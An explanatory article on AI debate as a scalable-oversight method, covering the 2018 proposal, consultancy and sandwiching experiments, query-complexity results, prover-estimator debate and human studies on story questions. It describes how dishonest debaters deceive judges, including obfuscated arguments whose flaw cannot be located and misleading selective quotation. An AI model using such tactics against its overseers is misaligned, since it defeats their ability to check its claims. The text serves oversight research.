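# Debate as an aid to reviewers and supervisors who check specialist claims

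## The problem of judging a claim one cannot fully check

Reviewers and supervisors regularly have to judge specialist claims they can only partly check. For example, a biologist refereeing a paper on nerve cells in mice may know the animals and the laboratory methods, and be able to tell whether the controls make sense. But the main result may rest on a mixed-effects model, a statistical technique for clustered measurements, and she has to give the editor a recommendation even though she has never fitted one.

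Debate is one procedure that might help the biologist. Two debaters, usually AI systems, argue for opposing answers to a question (in her case, whether the analysis supports the paper's conclusion) and criticise each other's arguments. A judge, here the biologist, reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. The judge can also be another AI model. Most of the evidence on debate comes from AI safety research, where the judge stands for someone who has to supervise a machine that knows more than they do. Whether that evidence applies to the biologist depends on what exactly she lacks.

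### Three expertise gaps

An expertise gap is anything the debaters have that the judge lacks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate*, and hoped to learn from debates in which the experts had much more time than the judge, a large amount of outside information, or expertise that the judge lacked.

A judge may have no access to the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had read the stories and could reveal short verbatim excerpts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used much the same arrangement with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, as debaters. These judges would have understood the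 stories well enough if they had been able to read them. The arrangement goes back to a 2018 suggestion by Irving and colleagues. Few AI systems at the time could reason better than a person about anything worth debating, so they proposed giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead, by hiding information from the judge.

Lacking knowledge of the field is a different handicap, and giving the judge a document does not remove it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people without the relevant training to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no secret text, only the broader knowledge of a stronger model.

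The biologist fits neither description. She has the paper in front of her and knows most of the field, but she lacks a neighbouring skill and probably time as well. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, make a similar point about people who commission software from an AI system: their weakness as supervisors comes partly from limited time and mental effort, as well as limited competence. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, likewise list limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Experimenters can create a shortage of time, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) did in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by giving participants five minutes to answer questions on a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30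 minutes to read. Those participants were ordinary readers, however, so their position still differs from that of a specialist who is short of time.

Each kind of judge needs something different from the debaters. An accurate quotation can settle the matter for someone who has not seen the text. A newcomer to the field may read the same quotation and not know what follows from it. A specialist may need only a page number, but she also has her own opinions, which a debater may have to overcome.

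The word "expert" causes much confusion here because it need not imply professional training. The "unreliable experts" in the title of Michael and colleagues' paper are the debaters, who count as experts because they have read the story. Khan and colleagues use "expert judge" to mean a judge who has the full text. When reading that debate lets non-experts judge experts, it helps to check what information the experts had, which may be only a short story.

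### Scalable oversight and the 2018 proposal

AI developers face the biologist's difficulty on a larger scale. They train language models partly on human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot easily evaluate. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. AISI describes the general strategy as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

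Irving and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to judge claims that a person cannot fully check. They began by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. Some harder ones, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well. In still harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and a second system can help by pointing it out. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus, though, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer the reply.

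In a debate, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, and neither has to lie. Experimenters usually change that rule and assign one debater the wrong answer, to test whether honesty wins when someone argues against it.

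The theoretical case for debate uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge is modeled as a fast algorithm H that reads a statement and returns true or false. Alone, H can answer a question q only if it belongs to a problem that a computer can solve quickly (the class P). If one agent supplies supporting evidence x, H can handle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes the check (the class NP). If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x passes the check whatever the objection y. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play covers PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

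Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a claim it cannot check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the false part, and so on until they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. For a number with 100 binary digits, the dispute takes about 100 halvings, whereas a direct count would have to cover up to 2^100 candidates. Apart from the one test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

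Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve it. The result assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge who makes no mistakes in her small task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework also assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

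The 2018 proposal also differs from the biologist's use of it because Irving and colleagues meant debate as a training method. Once training has made honest argument the winning strategy, users can take the agent's answer without holding a debate. A reviewer who reads a debate before she decides, however, needs that particular debate to lead her to the right verdict.

### The premise as a hypothesis

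Whether used for training or for a single decision, debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. The premise is best read as the hypothesis both that the opponent can find the flaw in a false claim and that the judge can recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.

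Suppose the mouse paper reports measurements of twelve cells in each of three mice, and its model groups the cells by day of recording but has no term for the mouse. One debater calls the analysis standard. The other replies that cells from the same animal resemble each other, so the study has closer to three independent observations than thirty-six. The biologist cannot fit the model, but the debate has turned the statistical question into one she can check by looking for the missing term in the methods section and drawing on what she already knows about cells and animals.

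The debate could easily depend on a question that she can't settle by looking up a fact. Suppose the model does include the mouse, and the debaters disagree over whether three animals are enough to estimate how much animals vary. Both cite textbooks, and she has to decide which of them she finds more convincing.

Irving and colleagues imagine a judge with no category theory who must rule on one step of a very long proof in that field. In principle she can check that the step follows from statements both sides accept without knowing what the words mean, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about this and ask whether a debater could slip in a hidden flaw. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They also note that a debate follows a single line of argument, whereas many scientific judgements rest on several weak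 lines of evidence taken together. AISI adds the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case with a flaw that is very hard to find. The opponent may know that something is wrong but be unable to show where.

### What a debate has to beat

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand. Experimenters therefore need an unaided baseline, the judge's accuracy on the same kind of question with no adviser. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive judge", who sees only the question and the possible answers. They also needed this baseline because their model judges might have been trained on the stories the questions were about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls the same condition direct question-answering. Carro and colleagues instead ask every judge for an answer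 and a confidence rating before the debate, to see which judges change their minds and in which direction.

With two possible answers, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and a judge who has not seen the story can do little better. A specialist can usually do better than guess, so debate has less room to improve on her unaided verdict and more opportunity to lead her to abandon a correct one. Accuracy without debate is therefore an especially important baseline for specialists.

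A judge who beats the unaided baseline after a debate might have learned just as much from talking to one debater, since the debaters know things that she does not. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to isolate the effect of an opponent. In this setup, a single consultant argues for one answer, which is the wrong one half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could see as much argument per round as in a debate. Khan and colleagues did the same by allowing consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150.

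Consultancy also resembles how people already use AI systems. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same situation as the judge in a consultancy. But Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, with an adviser who sets out to deceive in half of all sessions, and they acknowledge that a real model may be right much more often. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent, but would score 90 per cent with an adviser that is right nine times in ten. Debate could therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin and still not help a reviewer who has a good adviser. Kenton and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Experiments with these comparisons have so far given mixed results.

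### Sandwiching: who knows the right answer?

All of these comparisons require somebody to mark the judge's verdicts, which is awkward because they concern answers the judge cannot evaluate. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a workaround she called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

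In one of her examples, specialists use demonstrations and feedback to train a model to answer questions in economics or physics, and people who know very little about the subject then try to bring a model to the same standard. She describes similar projects with people who cannot program and with people who barely know one of the two languages in a translation. To help them, models might explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, many people might split up the problem, or the model might be made to explain itself in simpler terms. She thought debate might fit under the last of these.

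Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with a capable but unreliable model until they are confident in the result, without any help from experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts only evaluate how well the non-experts did at the end. This restriction makes the exercise informative because people supervising a system that outperforms every specialist would have nobody to ask. For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues used exam and reading questions with known answers in place of live experts. They also left out one participant in each task who did so well unaided that there was hardly a gap left to study. Michael and colleagues' debates are a variant of this design in which human debaters who had read the story take the role of the more capable AI.

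One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* doubted that the proposal was promising. The commenter compared the non-expert to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, and the model to the lawyer who drafts it. People have had this problem for centuries, the commenter argued, and owners who know contract law still usually get better contracts. Another commenter suggested that researchers could simulate non-experts cheaply by taking people who can do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts.

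That last suggestion comes closest to the biologist's situation. A sandwiching experiment that matched her case would have biologists judge and statisticians supply the correct answers. In the usual design, specialists supply the answers and someone else judges, so even a clear success for debate would not show how specialists behave as judges. The design also needs specialists who agree on the answer, but they often disagree about the papers that give referees the most trouble.

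## How a debate over a specialist claim is run

An experiment on debate needs a question whose answer the researchers already know and a wrong answer that a debater can plausibly defend. Michael and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about stories and kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. For the opposing answer, they used the wrong option that these readers had most often named as the best distractor. Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions about ten developments in science and technology. They covered ten subtopics for each development and wrote one true and one false statement for each subtopic.

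Some bad questions get through anyway. When Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that had ended in a wrong verdict, they found a faulty question or answer key in 13 per cent of them. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that debaters could not always tell what a physics problem meant. They added a "question-definer", who explains the wording to the debaters without seeing the debate or the answer. Claims about a research paper need the same care. Asking whether the data support the reported effect at the reported level of significance leaves debaters less room to argue over wording than asking whether an analysis is "sound".

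### Assigning the sides

Researchers usually assign the two answers to the debaters at random. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues also had each model argue both sides and averaged its win rates. Because one debater always defends the wrong answer, the judge cannot infer anything from the fact that a debater is defending an answer.

The drawback is that one debater has to argue for a falsehood, which a model trained to be truthful may do weakly. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one general stance throughout. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting debaters choose their side, but if both choose the same answer, the judge may never hear the case against it.

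In a third arrangement, one debater proposes and defends an answer, while the other acts as a critic, looking for flaws without necessarily defending a rival answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, recommend this for open-ended work, where there is no set list of answers to assign to the debaters. In their example, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. This arrangement suits peer review well because the paper already serves as the proposal.

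### Statements, quotations and replies

The judge first records a prior belief, the answer he or she favours before reading any argument. The debaters then write their opening statements. The rest of the exchange varies between experiments.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of turns | Openings together, then one after the other | Together in every round | Together in every round |
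| Limit per turn | 750 characters, at most 250 of them quotation | 150 words | 100 words |
| Number of rounds | The judge decides when to stop | Three | Three |
| Quotations from a hidden source | Yes; the interface highlights them | Yes; a program checks them | No hidden source |
| Judge's questions | In every round | In one version | None |
| Verdict | A probability for each answer | An answer, with a confidence rating from human judges | An answer and a confidence rating, before and after |

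Debaters who write at the same time cannot see each other's statement until the next round. This is fairer than taking turns, because judges may favour whoever speaks second, as Carro and colleagues note from earlier work, but it means replies arrive a round late. Michael and colleagues compromised by using simultaneous openings and alternating replies. They also held back each speech until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have revealed the answer.

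The order of the arguments on the page matters too. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges had strong biases, so they ran every judgement twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. Model judges also tend to pick the longer argument, which is one reason for word limits. Carro and colleagues kept turns short mainly to hold the attention of human judges.

When the judge cannot see the source, quotations are the only evidence that does not depend on trusting a debater. Khan and colleagues used a tool that checks each quotation against the text and labels it as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. The tool catches invented quotations, but a debater can still quote accurately and leave out the next sentence, so the opponent has to point out the omission. Barnes and Christiano saw debaters make only correct claims that were misleading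 in combination, and they changed the rules so that the opponent could dispute the inference separately.

Some debaters said something ambiguous early on and later settled on whichever meaning helped them. A remedy called cross-examination is to save a copy of the AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy does not know what has been said since. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

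A judge who can ask questions can request a clarification or tell one side that it needs to prove a point. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge also gave updated probabilities each round, which the debaters could see. Debaters can learn from these which points the judge has not understood and which arguments are working, and this helps a dishonest debater as much as an honest one. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but did not show them to the debaters.

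### The verdict and the reward

At the end of the debate, the judge picks an answer and states how confident they are in it. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability and scored it with the formula log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A perfect score is zero, and a judge who stops at once with 50 per cent on each answer scores −1. Judges get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a judge who believes an answer is 70 per cent likely can expect about −0.88 from saying so, and about −1.35 from claiming 95 per cent. Carro and colleagues instead collected confidence ratings from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, so a rating of 50 does not mean that the judge thinks the two answers are equally likely.

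Each extra round carries a small penalty because debaters with unlimited time could reveal the whole story, and the expertise gap would disappear. The penalty may also have encouraged judges to rush. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. These errors don't show whether later rounds help in general.

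In the same experiment, the debaters' score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. Computing this score doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so developers could use it to train AI systems on questions that have no answer key. For the same reason, it also rewards persuading the judge of a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues imitated such training without changing the models' weights. In their strongest debates, a debater generated 16 candidate arguments, and a second model selected the one most likely to persuade the judge.

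Barnes and Christiano explain why the score should depend on probabilities instead of just on who wins. Suppose an honest debater says an event is 98 per cent likely and a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability whenever the event happens, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100.

### An invented example: 200 cells from four animals

In this invented example, researchers inject two mice with a drug and two with saline. The next day they prepare slices of brain tissue and record the firing rate of 50 nerve cells from each mouse. They compare the 100 treated cells with the 100 untreated ones, using a test that treats every cell as an independent observation, and report that the drug raises the firing rate, with p < 0.001. A biologist has to decide whether the data support that conclusion at that level of significance. One debater defends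 the paper and the other criticises it. The biologist does not know that three statisticians have already agreed that the data do not support the conclusion at that level. Before reading anything, she gives the paper a 70 per cent chance of being right.

In the first round, each debater writes without seeing the other's statement. The defender argues that 200 cells is a large sample and that the test is standard, and quotes the p-value. The critic argues that the cells are not independent, because cells from the same mouse share its genes, age and injection. The critic quotes the sentence that gives the number of mice. The biologist finds both cases reasonable and lowers her estimate of the paper's chances to 55 per cent. She asks the defender why the number of mice should not matter.

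The defender replies that the researchers recorded each cell separately and that recording 50 cells per mouse gives a very precise average for each mouse. The critic accepts this but says it applies only to those four mice. Recording another 5,000 of their cells would reveal nothing about how a fifth mouse would respond, and the two treated mice might have had fast-firing cells before treatment. The biologist asks both sides what fact would decide whether to count cells or mice.

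In the third round they agree on the rule that the independent units are whatever received the treatment separately. The defender claims that these were the cells, and quotes a sentence saying that the recordings took place in slices. The critic replies that the quotation is accurate but is about the recording, and cites the page that describes the injections. The biologist reads that page and finds that each mouse received one injection, a day before the slices were cut. The independent units are therefore the four mice, two in each group. She assigns the critic's answer a probability of 90 per cent.

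Under Michael and colleagues' formula, she scores about −0.25, including the penalty for continuing twice. She would have scored −1.15 if she had stopped after the first round. The critic scores −0.15 and the defender −3.32. She has not learned to fit a mixed-effects model, but she can tell the editor what is wrong. A t-test comparing the averages of two mice with those of two others has 2 degrees of freedom instead of 198, so the difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors, rather than about 2, to reach p < 0.05. The drug may still work, but this analysis greatly overstates the evidence for it.

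The debate went well partly because the defender accepted the rule. A more skilful defender could have argued that cells from one mouse are only weakly correlated. A standard formula gives the effective number of observations as 200/(1 + 49ρ), where ρ is the correlation between cells from the same animal. The effective number is 200 if ρ is 0, about 34 if ρ is 0.1, and 4 if ρ is 1. The debaters would then be arguing about the value of ρ, which they could not estimate precisely from four mice, and the biologist would again face a statistical question she cannot judge.

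### How much the judge has to read

The biologist settled the dispute by checking a single passage. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how far debate can, in theory, reduce what a judge has to check. It defines a query as one bit, a single 0 or 1, that the judge reads from either the input or the debate transcript. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of queries that lets the judge always reach the right answer, provided the honest debater plays correctly. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the debaters may write far more than the judge reads.

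The main technique is a form of cross-examination. Suppose a computation consists of many elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step whose result he claims does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs, and checks whether the result is correct. With s steps, the pointer takes log₂(s) bits, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits.

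The same technique works on the judge's own reasoning. If a judge could decide a long debate by reading all of it and carrying out a lengthy but feasible calculation, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to one wrong step in it. This leads to the main theorem, that the problems a judge can decide with O(log n) queries, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is the class PSPACE from the 2018 proposal, plus a fixed piece of extra information of moderate length for each input size. So if debate can settle a problem efficiently, it can do so with a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which means that doubling the input adds a constant number of queries.

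The judge cannot use many fewer queries than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge needs at least log₂(n) queries, because a judge who reads fewer bits has too few possible query paths to reach all n positions. Letting the judge choose queries at random saves at most a few queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the bound with a million-bit input, for which they say a judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ of a million and leaves out the constant hidden by the big-O notation. Their formula gives about 43 queries if checking the debate takes n² steps and about 63 if it takes n³, both still tiny compared with a million.

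The assumptions matter more than the constant. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a wrong step if there is one. The judge follows a fixed procedure that both debaters know, and never misreads anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list three open problems: debaters with limited power, judges whose workings nobody can inspect, and tests with real language models. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort. The biologist needed only one fact about the injections, but to use it she had to read a passage of the methods and know what slicing involves.

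### Arguments too long to refute

Barnes and Christiano had already found problems with the assumption that Bob finds the wrong step. In their debates on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater denies that it has any, chooses some number X, and makes two claims: no prime factor is smaller than X, and no prime factor is larger than X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which, because knowing would be a step towards factoring the number. Splitting one of the claims again leaves the honest debater with the same problem.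 Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it has factors. They thought the dishonest arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

They also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater chooses a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and the debater need not know which. Defending each of them in the same way with a new statement gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

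An honest argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano partly outlined honest arguments for their physics problems, and the outlines had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument filled in. The two debaters might disagree only over whether a step in such an outline was certain or 96 per cent likely. If 30 steps are each 96 per cent likely and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 29 per cent. A judge who cannot tell 96 per cent from certainty therefore cannot tell whether to trust the conclusion.

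One solution is to make a debater write down the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in 2023 that require this, and under them an honest debater with limited computing power can win. However, this loses much of the benefit of debate, because the debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed part and leave the rest unwritten. In the programming example, whoever wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece of it works.

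It is unclear how often the problem occurs outside those experiments. Barnes and Christiano found the tactic less obviously useful in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater already had simpler ones, such as changing the subject. The 2025 agenda of UK AISI's alignment team lists whether obfuscated arguments emerge in AI debates as an open question. Later experiments found no trace of them, but Irving thinks most were too small or too shallow to detect the problem.

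### The prover-estimator protocol

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the honest critic does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judge rules directly on a claim small enough to check.

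Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. In the earlier rounds, an error is an inconsistency between his figures, as when he calls a claim unlikely but gives its parts probabilities that make it likely. In the last round, it is a disagreement with the human judge. The points at stake grow each round, so Bob cannot gain points overall by lying early and correcting himself later.

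Suppose Alice has divided a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that subclaim in the same way, his error in the next round falls to about one point. She earns almost nothing, because she cannot show that any of his figures is unreasonable. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth.

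Alice can lose even with a correct argument, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many of its steps. The proof therefore requires her to have a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small errors in the subclaims. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, and a small ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of reasoning where every step has to hold, ρ equals the number of steps.

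This directly affects how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims in each of three rounds, picking subclaims at random would take about 1,000 debates to catch a single flaw. With ρ = 4, it would take roughly 64, but for a strict chain of ten steps, ρ is 10 and the number stays at about 1,000.

An honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and she and Bob must have similar abilities. Irving says that if Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. Bob's computing needs are "comparable" to hers only in a loose sense, because the bound in the proof contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. A trained model might need far less, but nobody has shown this. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it does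 not assure a reviewer that a particular verdict is right.

The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 revision corrects this by bounding the error in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol does not solve her original examples. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to recognise the long, fragile arguments that are correct. Prover-estimator debate rejects those along with the bad ones. She also thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics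 and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving identify only one general source of stable arguments, independent evidence, and they ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. The biologist would face this difficulty if the defender of the mouse paper added two more measurements from the same four animals.

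## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source

The best-known debate experiments use multiple-choice reading questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). *QuALITY* was built to test whether language models could understand documents of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The question writers had read the whole text. Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming or searching for a keyword often fails. Human accuracy was 93.5 per cent, against 55.4 per cent for the models of the time.

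Researchers mostly use the science-fiction stories in the collection for debates. Few people know the plots, and in 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out giving each answer a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being correct.

One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The line alone doesn't settle the matter, since one writer took it at face value and the other argued that bounty hunters would make exactly this demand. In reply, another writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the machine's assurance that its masters only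 want to question and examine the passengers.

A reviewer without the raw data is in a similar position to the judge in a story debate. The biologist refereeing the mouse paper sees the averages and figures the researchers selected, and may never see the recordings behind them. The judge also depends on excerpts chosen by someone who wants a particular verdict, from a source too long to fit in the debate.

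Refereeing a paper differs from judging these debates in several ways, however. Anyone who reads English can understand a sentence from a story, but a table of firing rates means little without some analysis. Both debaters have read the story, whereas a critic of a paper has often seen no more of the data than the referee has. A quotation checker can confirm that a sentence appears in the story, and the story's accuracy is not in question, but raw data may contain errors or leave out an animal that died. A referee also usually has an opinion about the paper's conclusion before she reads any argument.

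### Two studies that found no benefit

In the earliest of these experiments, the judges could see the story only briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct or the incorrect answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because false answers are harder to defend. The writers worked independently, so neither side replied to the other.

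The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. They worked in turn with the story alone, the story and quotations, and the story, quotations and arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. On about half of the questions, for example, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with quotations and 71.7 per cent with arguments as well. Ninety-one judges answered a survey afterwards. Those who said they read the quotations had been more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Twenty-one said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them because they were too misleading.

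Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that debate might need rebuttals, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they had ten professional writers add a counter-argument to each of the existing arguments. The researchers kept the better 16 of 32 candidate judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement and allowed them to abstain.

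Judges who had the story and quotations but no arguments were right 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.1 per cent of the time, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the opening arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. Excluding abstentions, judges were right about 81 per cent of the time without arguments and 78 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, and the arguments still did not help. Bad writing is an unlikely explanation, because two people who rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 gave an average above 7, and rated those for correct answers higher than those for incorrect ones.

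### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judges read the story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

The study included 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of the 154 debates between people and 74 per cent of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimate that a judge could achieve at most about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

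This is weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and samples of this size give it a margin of error of about ten points either way. The two conditions are also not perfectly matched, because the researchers did not design the consultancy condition until June and the group of debaters changed over time. They repeated the analysis with partial controls for this.

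GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was also tested as a debater and as a consultant. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in 87 AI debates and 80 per cent of the time in 76 AI consultancies, so the opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 argued poorly. In its debates, 35 per cent of the quoted material had already appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3 per cent in debates between people, and judges gave it low marks for answering its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it was a consultant defending the wrong answer, whereas human consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40 per cent of sessions. When GPT-4 defended the right answer as a consultant, judges were right only 74 per cent of the time.

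Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and more skilled consultants make consultancy less accurate. The four averages fit that pattern, but neither AI figure differs significantly from the human ones.

### Model debaters and the effect of persuasiveness

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of the model, and picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. They recruited 30 people as judges and, without using the answer key, kept 21 based on the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another.

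In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. The difference was statistically significant for judges who read a finished transcript (p = 0.001). Unaided judges reached 60 per cent, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so the apparent gain of 28 points from debate is only approximate. Earlier trials with other prompts and word limits produced similar results, with accuracy between 86 and 92 per cent in debates of this kind.

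Model judges did less well. GPT-4-Turbo was right 76 per cent of the time after a debate, 54 per cent after a consultancy and 48 per cent unaided. With the whole story in front of it, it reached 92.5 per cent. Khan and colleagues summarise such results as the "performance gap recovered":

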